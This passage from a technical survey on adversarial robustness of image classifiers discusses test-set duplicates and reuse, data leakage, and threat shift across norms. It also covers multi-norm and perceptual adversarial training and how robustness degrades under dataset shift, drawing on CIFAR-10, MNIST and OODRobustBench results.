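The family is narrow. It excludes the same pictures brightened by 10/255 or moved one pixel to the left, since the move changes values along the edges of objects by far more than 8/255. It also excludes a different collection of frog photographs, unless each photograph happens to lie within 8/255 of an old one.

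The family also excludes changes in how often each picture occurs, even if no pixel changes. In the two-picture example, robust accuracy is 50% because A and B are equally common, but it would be 10% if A made up 90% of the pictures. No D′ in the family has those frequencies, because "light" pictures can't become "dark" ones. An attacker who picks the starting pictures changes the frequencies in this way.

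The Wasserstein argument doesn't justify extending the score from the test pictures to D either. Staib and Jegelka pointed out that if D lies within ε₁ of the sample, robustness to ε₁ + ε₂ on the sample guarantees robustness to ε₂ on D. For photographs, ε₁ would be far too large for this to help, just as the distance between real and synthetic pictures is. Extending the score from 10,000 pictures to D relies instead on independent sampling, so it matters whether CIFAR-10's test pictures were sampled independently.

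### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10's makers removed many near-duplicates, but not all of them. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a small network to find the training picture most similar to each test picture, and one person then inspected the closest pairs. They found 286 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None was an exact copy, and most came from the same camera shot with a different crop, stretch or colour balance. Recht and colleagues used their own definition of a duplicate and counted about 800.

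The 39 duplicates within the test set violate independence, but even if each always had the same result as the example it duplicates, the interval would widen by less than 1%.

Duplicates across the training and test sets are a bigger problem, because a network can classify them correctly by memorizing the training copies. A ResNet-110 misclassified none of the duplicated pictures, but 5.3% of the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points, and only two networks swapped places in the ranking.

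These figures are for clean accuracy. The effect on robust accuracy could be larger, because adversarially trained networks are much more robust on training pictures than on new ones. To calculate an upper limit, suppose that a network with a robust accuracy of 74% resists the attack on all 286 duplicated pictures. It then resists the attack on 7,114 of the other 9,714, or 73.2%, so the duplicates add 0.8 points. With 800 duplicates, accuracy on the rest would be 71.7%, and the duplicates would add 2.3 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a stretched or recoloured copy can easily differ from the original by more than 8/255. It may be smaller still for networks that train mostly on synthetic pictures.

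### Years of reuse of one test set

Researchers have tested classifiers on the same 10,000 pictures for well over a decade. Each paper builds on designs that scored well on them, so the classifiers are no longer independent of the test set. In an extreme case, someone could train hundreds of mediocre networks, keep those that happened to do well on the test pictures and combine their votes. The combination would score well on those pictures for reasons that don't carry over to new ones.

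According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), if researchers choose k models without looking at the n test images, the largest error in any of the k scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow to the order of √(k/n). For the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey, these come to about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. An error of 10 points would cancel out much of the progress on the leaderboard.

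Recht and colleagues built a new test set, called CIFAR-10.1, to see whether anything like this had happened to clean accuracy. CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a larger collection sorted by keyword. The researchers took about 2,000 unused pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran no classifier on the pictures until the set was complete. All 30 classifiers scored lower on the new set than on the original test set, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

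Two other results suggest that the drop isn't overfitting to the old test set, though it looks like it. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.6 extra points on the new set, and the ranking barely changed. If designers had only fitted the old test pictures, the newest and best networks should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also reshuffled CIFAR-10 itself, moving pictures from the old training set into the test set and the old test pictures into the training set.

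| Network | Original test set | Five reshuffled test sets | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.0% | 93.5% to 94.0% | 84.9% |
| WideResNet | 95.9% | 96.0% to 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2% to 97.4% | 93.0% |

The networks did slightly better on the reshuffled sets, when they should have done worse if they were tuned to quirks of the original test pictures. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to a small difference in distribution that remained between the two test sets despite careful matching.

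Results on other benchmarks are similar. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found no more overfitting of this kind on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 experiments take less compute and the dataset has probably seen more tuning. The cleanest evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions and keeps a second test set hidden until the end. The public and hidden sets come from the same distribution, so distribution shift can't confound the comparison. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a study of about a hundred competitions found little overfitting to the public set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by these findings.

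Mania and colleagues offer part of an explanation. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made mistakes independently. If two models fail on the same pictures, a test set that is easy by chance raises both scores, so choosing the higher-scoring model exploits little of that luck.

A direct experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight CIFAR-10 designs with 30 random settings at a time and chose the best setting using either the test set or separate validation images. In 48.3% of runs both choices gave the same test accuracy, nearly always because they picked the same settings. On average, the gain from choosing on the test set was about half of the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking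 of designs hardly changed. However, a whole field tries far more than 30 settings over the years.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns clean accuracy. Luck affects robust scores more, because the standard error of a 74% score is about 2.6 times that of a 97% score on the same number of pictures. Still, Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 were also more robust there. When Rice and colleagues chose the stopping epoch on the test set instead of on held-out pictures, they gained only 0.2 points. So the order of the leaderboard is probably sound, but nobody has ruled out that the scores are inflated by a point or so. Designers also reuse AutoAttack, and a new test set wouldn't reveal a defence that had adapted to the attack.

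### Leakage through extra training data

Test pictures can also reach the classifier through extra training pictures. Recht and colleagues found that every picture in CIFAR-10 has an exact copy in Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million pictures from which Carmon and colleagues took their 500,000 unlabelled pictures. A random selection of 500,000 would contain about 60 of the 10,000 test pictures. A selection of pictures that resemble CIFAR-10 would contain far more unless somebody removed the test pictures first.

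Leaking a few test pictures into training raises the robust-accuracy score only slightly. If 60 of 10,000 test pictures leaked and the network became robust on all of them, a score of 74% would rise by about 0.16 points, because the network would have resisted the attack on most of them anyway. Under the same assumption, a leak of 1,000 pictures would add 2.6 points.

Leakage is harder to check for in pre-training data. Tiny Images came from internet search engines, so a network or image generator trained on a large web collection may have seen the same photographs at full size. Comparing files pixel by pixel wouldn't find these copies. Measurements of clean accuracy on near-duplicates suggest that a network can benefit from such copies, but they don't show how much leakage has raised any robust score.

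### Random changes instead of the worst one

All of these scores suppose that the attacker finds the worst change. Probabilistic robustness drops this and asks how likely the classifier is to stay right when the change is random. For a picture x with label y,

PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, where δ comes from a chosen noise distribution

*PRBench* compares the two measures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. With uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, about 8/255, an ordinary network stays right 97.64% of the time, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.0%. As with the linear classifiers earlier, random noise causes far fewer errors than an attack of the same size.

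PGD training raises the figure for random noise to 99.63%, and *PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". The conclusion depends on how one counts. These percentages cover only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training makes that group smaller. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all test pictures that stay right:

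| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | about 0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| With PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

The noise columns leave out pictures that were misclassified at first and became right by chance. At a noise level of 0.03, the PGD-trained network does worst of the three, and at 0.08 the network trained on uniform noise does best. At 0.1, about three times the radius of the attack, the PGD-trained network leads with 81.0%, against 77.5% for the network trained on uniform noise. Someone who expects faint sensor noise and no attacker would do better with one of the other networks.

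In the Wasserstein result, test data with noise of up to ε is one of the distributions D′ that robust accuracy covers. Robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under such noise, but a very loose one. The PGD-trained network has a robust accuracy of 46.3% and an accuracy of 83.5% under the noise.

Probabilistic robustness also assumes that real-world changes to a picture follow the chosen noise distribution, but an attacker's changes won't. If 99.9% of random changes are harmless, an attacker who can try 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of finding a harmful one.

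## What if the attack is not the one used in training?

An adversarially trained network usually loses most of its robustness when the attacker alters images in a way not used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 50.7% accuracy under them at ε = 0.03, but only 16.0% when the attacker could instead make large changes to a few pixels. Both attacks started from images in the same test set, so the i.i.d. assumption held equally well for the starting images and only the attack differed. Such a change of attack is called threat shift, and it can be a larger ε, a different norm, or a change of colour, shape or position.

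### Thresholding on MNIST

MNIST shows most clearly what a network can learn from L-infinity attacks, because rounding each pixel to black or white stops most of these attacks. In an average digit, Tramèr and colleagues found over 80% of the pixels at exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% between 0.2 and 0.8. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across 0.5 only if it starts in that middle range. After rounding, the attack can therefore change at most 6% of the pixels the classifier sees, or about 47 of 784.

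An ordinary network with this rounding step had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack, about the same as the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That error rate alone would be weak evidence, because rounding leaves little gradient for a gradient attack to follow, but the limit of 47 pixels holds for any attack within the ball.

Tramèr and colleagues then extended the attack slightly by rotating each digit by 20 degrees before adding the L-infinity noise. The accuracy of both networks fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused an error rate below 5%. When they also flipped five random pixels per digit, the accuracy of both networks fell below 50%, since rounding can't repair a pixel that has changed completely from black to white.

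A model can also fail when the attack uses a larger ε, and retraining at that ε doesn't necessarily help. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the same MNIST design at ten values of ε. At 0.3 it reached 91.1% accuracy under attack. At 0.4 it scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, which is the score for calling every digit a 1. From ε = 0.5 upwards, no classifier could do better than guess, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. At 0.4, rounding would still recover every pixel that started as pure black or white, so the failure there probably comes from the training rather than the task.

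### Large changes to a few pixels

The L1 distance between two pictures is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. An L1 budget of 10 lets the attacker turn ten black MNIST pixels completely white, or spread the same total change over more pixels.

Sharma and Chen used three undefended networks to compute attacks that keep the L1 distance (the total change across all pixels) small, then tested them on the PGD-trained network. At one setting, 94.5% of these attacks succeeded with an average L1 distance of 34. PGD attacks reached their highest success rate, 99.9%, at ε = 0.8 and an L1 distance of 270. Sharma and Chen described the visual damage from the L1 attacks as minimal, but they judged it by eye, and the digits they displayed came from a weaker setting at which only 39.9% of the attacks succeeded.

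*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) provides better evidence, because it directly tested a network trained against L-infinity attacks on L1 attacks with a budget of 10. The network's accuracy was 12.1%, compared with 12.4% for an undefended network, so L-infinity training had added no robustness to these attacks.

A gradient-based L1 attack mostly missed the weakness, leaving the network with 66.9% accuracy. The Pointwise Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and tries to change as few pixels as possible, left it with 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the network's threshold filters, which ignore a black background pixel until it reaches about 0.3. Below that point the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show which pixels to change, even though the loss jumps once a pixel crosses the threshold. This flat region reflects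 real robustness to an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.3, which can't push a black pixel over the threshold, but it is gradient masking for an L1 attack, which can.

Adversarial training on MNIST therefore taught the network a rule that relies on the size of the allowed change and on ink being black and paper white. It did not necessarily teach the network anything more about the shapes of digits. Any rule that works inside the L-infinity ball satisfies the min-max objective, and this one is simple.

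On CIFAR-10, which has no such shortcut, some robustness carries over to L2 attacks. The CIFAR-10 network with 50.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks had 57.3% accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.5, close to the 61.6% of a network trained on L2 attacks. But 0.5 is a small radius, since changing every number in an image by 0.03 gives an L2 length of 1.66. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested a different L-infinity-trained network at an L2 radius of 1 and measured 19.2% accuracy.

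### Why resisting one attack can mean failing against another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum predicts it well.

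The L-infinity attacker may change every feature by 2η, which is tiny when d is large. The L1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p₀ = 95%, two simple classifiers would have these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity attack of 0.06 | L1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

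The L-infinity attacker can't reverse the strong feature but can shift all the weak ones to the values typical of the other class. The L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, but a total change of 2 hardly affects a sum that averages 300.

The theorem says that a cleverer combination of the features doesn't help. For any classifier, the average of its accuracies under the two attacks is at most 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. The proof is short. Take an input whose strong feature looks like class +1 and whose weak features look like class −1. It could be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and the two have exactly the same distribution. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse kind, with a strong feature of −1 and weak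 features of +1. Then

accuracy under the L-infinity attack = ½(1 + p − q)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(1 + q − p)

A classifier's accuracies against the two attacks always add up to 1, so any gain against one is an equal loss against the other. The strongest attacks of each kind are at least as effective as these two, so the total against them is at most 1.

A similar result holds for L-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, which makes it hard to find among the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all N positions and relying on the remaining weak features, but then the L-infinity attack defeats it. The average error is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

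The theorem requires that the two attacks together can erase the difference between the classes, and there is little reason to think they can on real images at the usual radii. An MNIST digit stays readable under random noise of 0.3, and in most cases it would also stay readable with ten pixels changed. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but suggested that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble that distribution. The trade-off would then be a property of current networks rather than of the images.

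### What the trade-off costs on real images

Tramèr and Boneh measured the trade-off by training networks against one type of attack and against several. The "average" method trains on one altered picture from every attack, and the "maximum" method trains only on the altered picture with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pictures. Union accuracy is the share of pictures on which every attack fails, so it can't exceed the lowest score against a single type.

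| Training | MNIST, L-infinity | MNIST, L1 | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | – | – | – |
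| Average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Maximum | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The CIFAR-10 radius for L-infinity is 4/255, half the usual one, so these scores are higher than those on RobustBench.

If there were no trade-off, one network could match the best specialist against every attack. Its union accuracy could then reach 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The best networks fell short by 19 points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10.

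Much of the MNIST shortfall may come from the training method. The networks trained on all three attacks also learned threshold filters, which resist L-infinity attacks but mask the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks use. The L1 and L2 attacks in training were therefore weaker than they seemed. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they could resist both attacks there, but this resistance did not carry over to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the networks memorised more because they found no features robust to both attacks. Having too few training pictures would also produce this pattern.

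Even a network with high union accuracy has been tested only against attackers who use one type of change at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who split the budget between types. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L-infinity noise with rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of networks trained on both by more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

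### Training on the union of attacks

The average and maximum methods run a separate attack inside each norm's ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combines them into one attack, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, MSD computes one L-infinity step, one L2 step and one L1 step from the current altered picture, and returns each result to the ball for its norm. It keeps the result with the highest loss and continues from there. Because MSD can switch between norms, it can reach pictures that the separate attacks miss.

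| Training | MNIST, L-infinity | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 90.3% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 50.7% | 15.6% |
| Average | 65.2% | 34.9% | 84.6% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Maximum | 51.0% | 42.1% | 81.0% | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 58.4% | 81.1% | 48.0% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, MSD gained 31 points of union accuracy over L-infinity training and lost less than 3 points of accuracy against L-infinity attacks. On MNIST, it lost 28 points against L-infinity attacks. This fits the thresholding account, because thresholds are an easy defense against L-infinity attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and a network trained with MSD relies on them less. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of its settings exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for the maximum method exceeded 40%.

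The main drawback of training against several attacks is computing time. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) put the training time of such methods at 6 to 10 times that of L-infinity training. They proposed a faster method that keeps L-infinity training but adds random noise to the input, adjusting the amount for each pixel value during training. Four L-infinity methods had union accuracies of about 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10. Adding the noise raised these by 14 to 20 percentage points and increased training time by roughly 10%.

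One proposed explanation is that L-infinity training makes the decision boundary flatter, so different types of attack push a picture in similar directions. In an ordinary network, L-infinity and L1 changes spread over almost all of roughly 3,000 directions. After adversarial training, changes of all three types lay mostly within about 250. This may also be why CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks in one norm are somewhat robust to attacks in others.

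Recent work still finds conflicts between attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and starts from an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network. Three more epochs of training against one attack could lower robustness to others, and training on a pixel attack lowered robustness to that same attack. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for several norms. It reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii, the harder of which is 8/255 for L-infinity, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. This claim rests on the paper's own comparison and covers only the three norms used in training.

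### Perceptual adversarial training

Training against a fixed list of attacks can't protect a model from an attack that isn't on the list. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to train against every change that a person wouldn't notice. No formula describes what people notice, so they approximated it with a distance called LPIPS. To compute it, a program runs the original and altered pictures through a neural network, rescales the internal activations (the numbers the network computes along the way), and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, is the usual min-max procedure with an LPIPS ball in place of the L-infinity ball.

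To check whether LPIPS distance is a good stand-in for human perception, they showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. This correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may still be a poor guide for a single picture.

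They then tested CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, L2 attacks of radius 1, StAdv (which shifts parts of the picture slightly) and ReColorAdv (which changes its colours). Perceptual training used none of these attacks. One version of it measured distances with the network being trained, and the other used AlexNet, an older image classifier.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | Perceptual attack |
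|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

L-infinity training also protected well against colour changes, on which an ordinary network scored only 0.4%, but hardly at all against small shifts. Perceptual training that used the network itself to measure distance matched the maximum method in a quarter of the training time, without training on any of the four attacks. The version that used AlexNet did better still, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than that of L-infinity training. Both versions scored about 20 points lower than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks.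 On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, union accuracy against five attacks was 32.5% for perceptual training and 0.5% for L-infinity training.

The last column shows a serious weakness in perceptual training. It gives accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues built, which stays within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original image. Perceptual training is meant to resist this kind of attack, yet its best network kept only 9.8% accuracy. The method gives a network some robustness to several familiar attacks, but is far from protecting it against all changes that people wouldn't notice.

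### Is a narrow threat model a fault?

Some researchers described the failure of L-infinity-trained MNIST networks under other norms as overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh called this "somewhat unfair", because Mądry and colleagues trained their network to resist L-infinity attacks, and it does. A fixed ball also lets researchers measure progress, because they can agree on one strong attack for it, as they did with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

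This is a good defence of L-infinity as a benchmark, but Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had reason to argue, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, that MNIST was far from solved. Their own defence compares how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce the input, and its robustness also depended on the norm. One version kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 8% under L-infinity attacks. A second version, which first converted the input to black and white, kept 77% under L-infinity attacks and 39% under L2 attacks. Testing with only one norm would have made one of the two versions look successful.

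A threat model can be precise without being limited to one norm. The union of three balls with stated radii is as exact as a single ball. Goodfellow uses norm balls because a program can copy the label from the starting image, and it can do the same for a digit rotated by 20 degrees. However, reliable attacks on a union are harder to build, so its scores are more likely to be too high. A sensible compromise is to keep the L-infinity score for comparing defences and add at least one attack that the designers left out of training. On MNIST, a single L1 test would have exposed the threshold filters.

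## What if the test images come from a different distribution?

An adversarially trained network loses much of its robustness when its test images come from a different source than its training images, even if the attack stays the same. In the largest comparison so far, CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks lost an average of 18 points of robust accuracy under such dataset shifts. Even when the training and test images come from the same distribution, adversarial training works much better on some versions of the same pictures than on others.

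### Retraining on altered pictures

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered every image in CIFAR-10 and MNIST without changing what it showed. They trained new networks on the altered training images and attacked the altered test images. The training and test images still came from the same distribution, so the i.i.d. assumption held as well as it does for the original datasets.

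For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each colour value x (between 0 and 1) away from middle grey:

x̂ = ½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p)

The level p sets the strength, and p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, so 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. At p = ∞ every value is 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards grey, so 0.6 becomes 0.52 at p = 1.

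The table gives results for a WideResNet under a 10-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The last column is the share of test images on which the attack couldn't change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Answers the attack couldn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
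| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Between the original images and level 16, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network falls by 2 points, while the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network rises by 36 points, more than the entire gain on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard since 2017. At level 16 the attack almost never changes the PGD-trained network's prediction, so the network also makes nearly all of its remaining mistakes on clean images.

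PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, but the 79.7% for PGD training in the bottom row is believable. Every pixel value in that row is 0 or 1, so rounding removes any change of up to 8/255, and an ordinary network with a rounding step would keep its full 80.3% under any attack in the ball. Rounding gives no such guarantee at levels 8 and 16. A network trained on those levels may respond very little to small pixel changes, which can mask gradients, so those scores could be somewhat too high.

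MNIST pictures are already nearly black and white, so Ding and colleagues blurred the edges of the digits instead. Ordinary training reached 98.5% to 99.3% accuracy on every version. With ε = 0.3, the robust accuracy of PGD training was 98.1% on digits rounded to black and white, 95.1% on the originals, and 83.1% on the most heavily blurred version.

They also trained a network with a method that proves an upper limit on the robust error instead of estimating it with an attack. With this method, the proven limit was 3.00% on the black-and-white digits and 37.70% on the original digits.

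### Why the distribution matters when the task doesn't change

If an alteration to the test images can be undone, it can't lower the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo it and then classify as before. The alteration can still lower the best possible robust accuracy, because the attacker changes the images after they have been altered. For example, halving the contrast of the images halves the differences between classes, but the attacker can still change each pixel by up to ε.

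In an extreme example from Ding and colleagues, each picture has 3,072 independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one version of the task, the class depends only on whether the first value is above 0.5. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change the class only if that value is within ε of 0.5, so the perfect classifier has a robust error of 6.3%.

In the other version, the class depends on whether the sum of all the values is above 1,536. The sum has a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker can shift it by about 96. Almost every picture is therefore vulnerable. An invertible rearrangement of the pictures turns the first task into the second, and a perfect classifier exists for both. (The paper's general bound on the robust error, 1 − 1/(4dε²), gives at least 92% here.)

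This proves that the distribution can determine how robust an accurate classifier is, but it doesn't show why CIFAR-10 is harder than its saturated version. Ding and colleagues tested two explanations.

The first possible explanation was that saturated pictures leave the attacker less room. A pixel value of exactly 1 can only decrease, so the part of the ball that contains valid pictures is smaller, by a factor of nearly 2^3,000 for fully saturated CIFAR-10. Letting the attack use values below 0 and above 1 removed this limit, but robust accuracy barely changed, falling from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original pictures and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated ones.

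They also considered the distance between classes, which increases with both saturation and robust accuracy. To separate the effect of distance from that of saturation, they reduced the contrast of the black-and-white and original MNIST digits until their classes were as close together as those of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was still 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the originals and 98.5% for the black-and-white digits, so distance between classes may contribute but can't be the whole explanation.

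### Benchmarks that depend on the camera

Cameras and photo software routinely make changes similar to saturation at level 16, though smaller. Gamma correction, a common adjustment of exposure, raises every pixel value to a power γ. Ding and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.6, which brightens a picture, to 1.4, which darkens it. The clean accuracy of ordinary training stayed almost constant, while both the clean and the robust accuracy of PGD training varied widely. Robust accuracy measured on one camera's pictures may therefore poorly predict robust accuracy on another's, even after retraining on the second camera's pictures.

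The choice of dataset can also change which of two tasks seems harder. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with a version that keeps only the outlines.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

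The outlines are harder to classify because they contain less information, but much easier to classify robustly because their pixels are either black or white. A new defence tested only on outlines would look excellent but might do badly on ordinary photographs.

### How OODRobustBench tests a shift

Retraining is often impossible, and the more common problem is that a finished network is given new kinds of images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured what happens in that case in *OODRobustBench* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). They collected 706 models, taking 187 from RobustBench and other published work and training the rest with 20 network designs. Most of the models fall into three groups: 396 CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, 239 CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks of radius 0.5, and 56 ImageNet models trained against L-infinity attacks of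 4/255.

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are corruptions, which a program applies to the ordinary test pictures at five levels of severity. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, fog, snow, frost, lower contrast and JPEG compression. The other eight are natural shifts, meaning separate collections of pictures with the same classes:

| For CIFAR-10 | For ImageNet |
|---|---|
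| CIFAR-10.1, the new test set by Recht and colleagues | ImageNet-V2, a new set of 10,000 pictures |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new set from the same source | ImageNet-A, pictures chosen because ordinary networks got them wrong |
| CINIC, ImageNet photographs reduced to CIFAR-10's size | ImageNet-R, artistic versions of the objects |
| CIFAR10-R, artistic versions reduced to the same size | ObjectNet, objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints |

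In each test, the attacker starts from the shifted image and may change every pixel value by up to the same ε as in training, so the attack adds to the shift. A foggy image, for example, already differs from the original by far more than 8/255, and the attacker then searches within 8/255 of the foggy version.

The overall score for dataset shift is the mean of two averages, one over all corruptions and severities and the other over the four natural shifts. Each natural shift therefore counts for 1/8 of the score, and each corruption at one severity counts for 1/150.

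Every model needed 80 rounds of attack, which would have taken too long with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues instead used MM5, a minimum-margin attack that is about 32 times faster. On the original test pictures, its scores differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points. The same check on corrupted pictures covered only ten models, and MM5's scores were 0.1 to 0.4 points too high. These errors are too small to affect the main results.

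Six further tests use the original pictures with attacks that the models didn't train on. For the main CIFAR-10 group, these are an L-infinity attack with a larger radius (12/255), an L2 attack, small spatial distortions, colour changes and two perceptual attacks.

### How much robustness survives

The average losses, in percentage points of robust accuracy, were as follows.

| Models | Loss under dataset shift | Loss under threat shift |
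|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity training | 27 | 22 |

The 42-point loss for L2 training is partly due to the chosen radii. One of the new attacks can change every pixel value by 8/255, which amounts to an L2 distance more than three times the radius used in L2 training.

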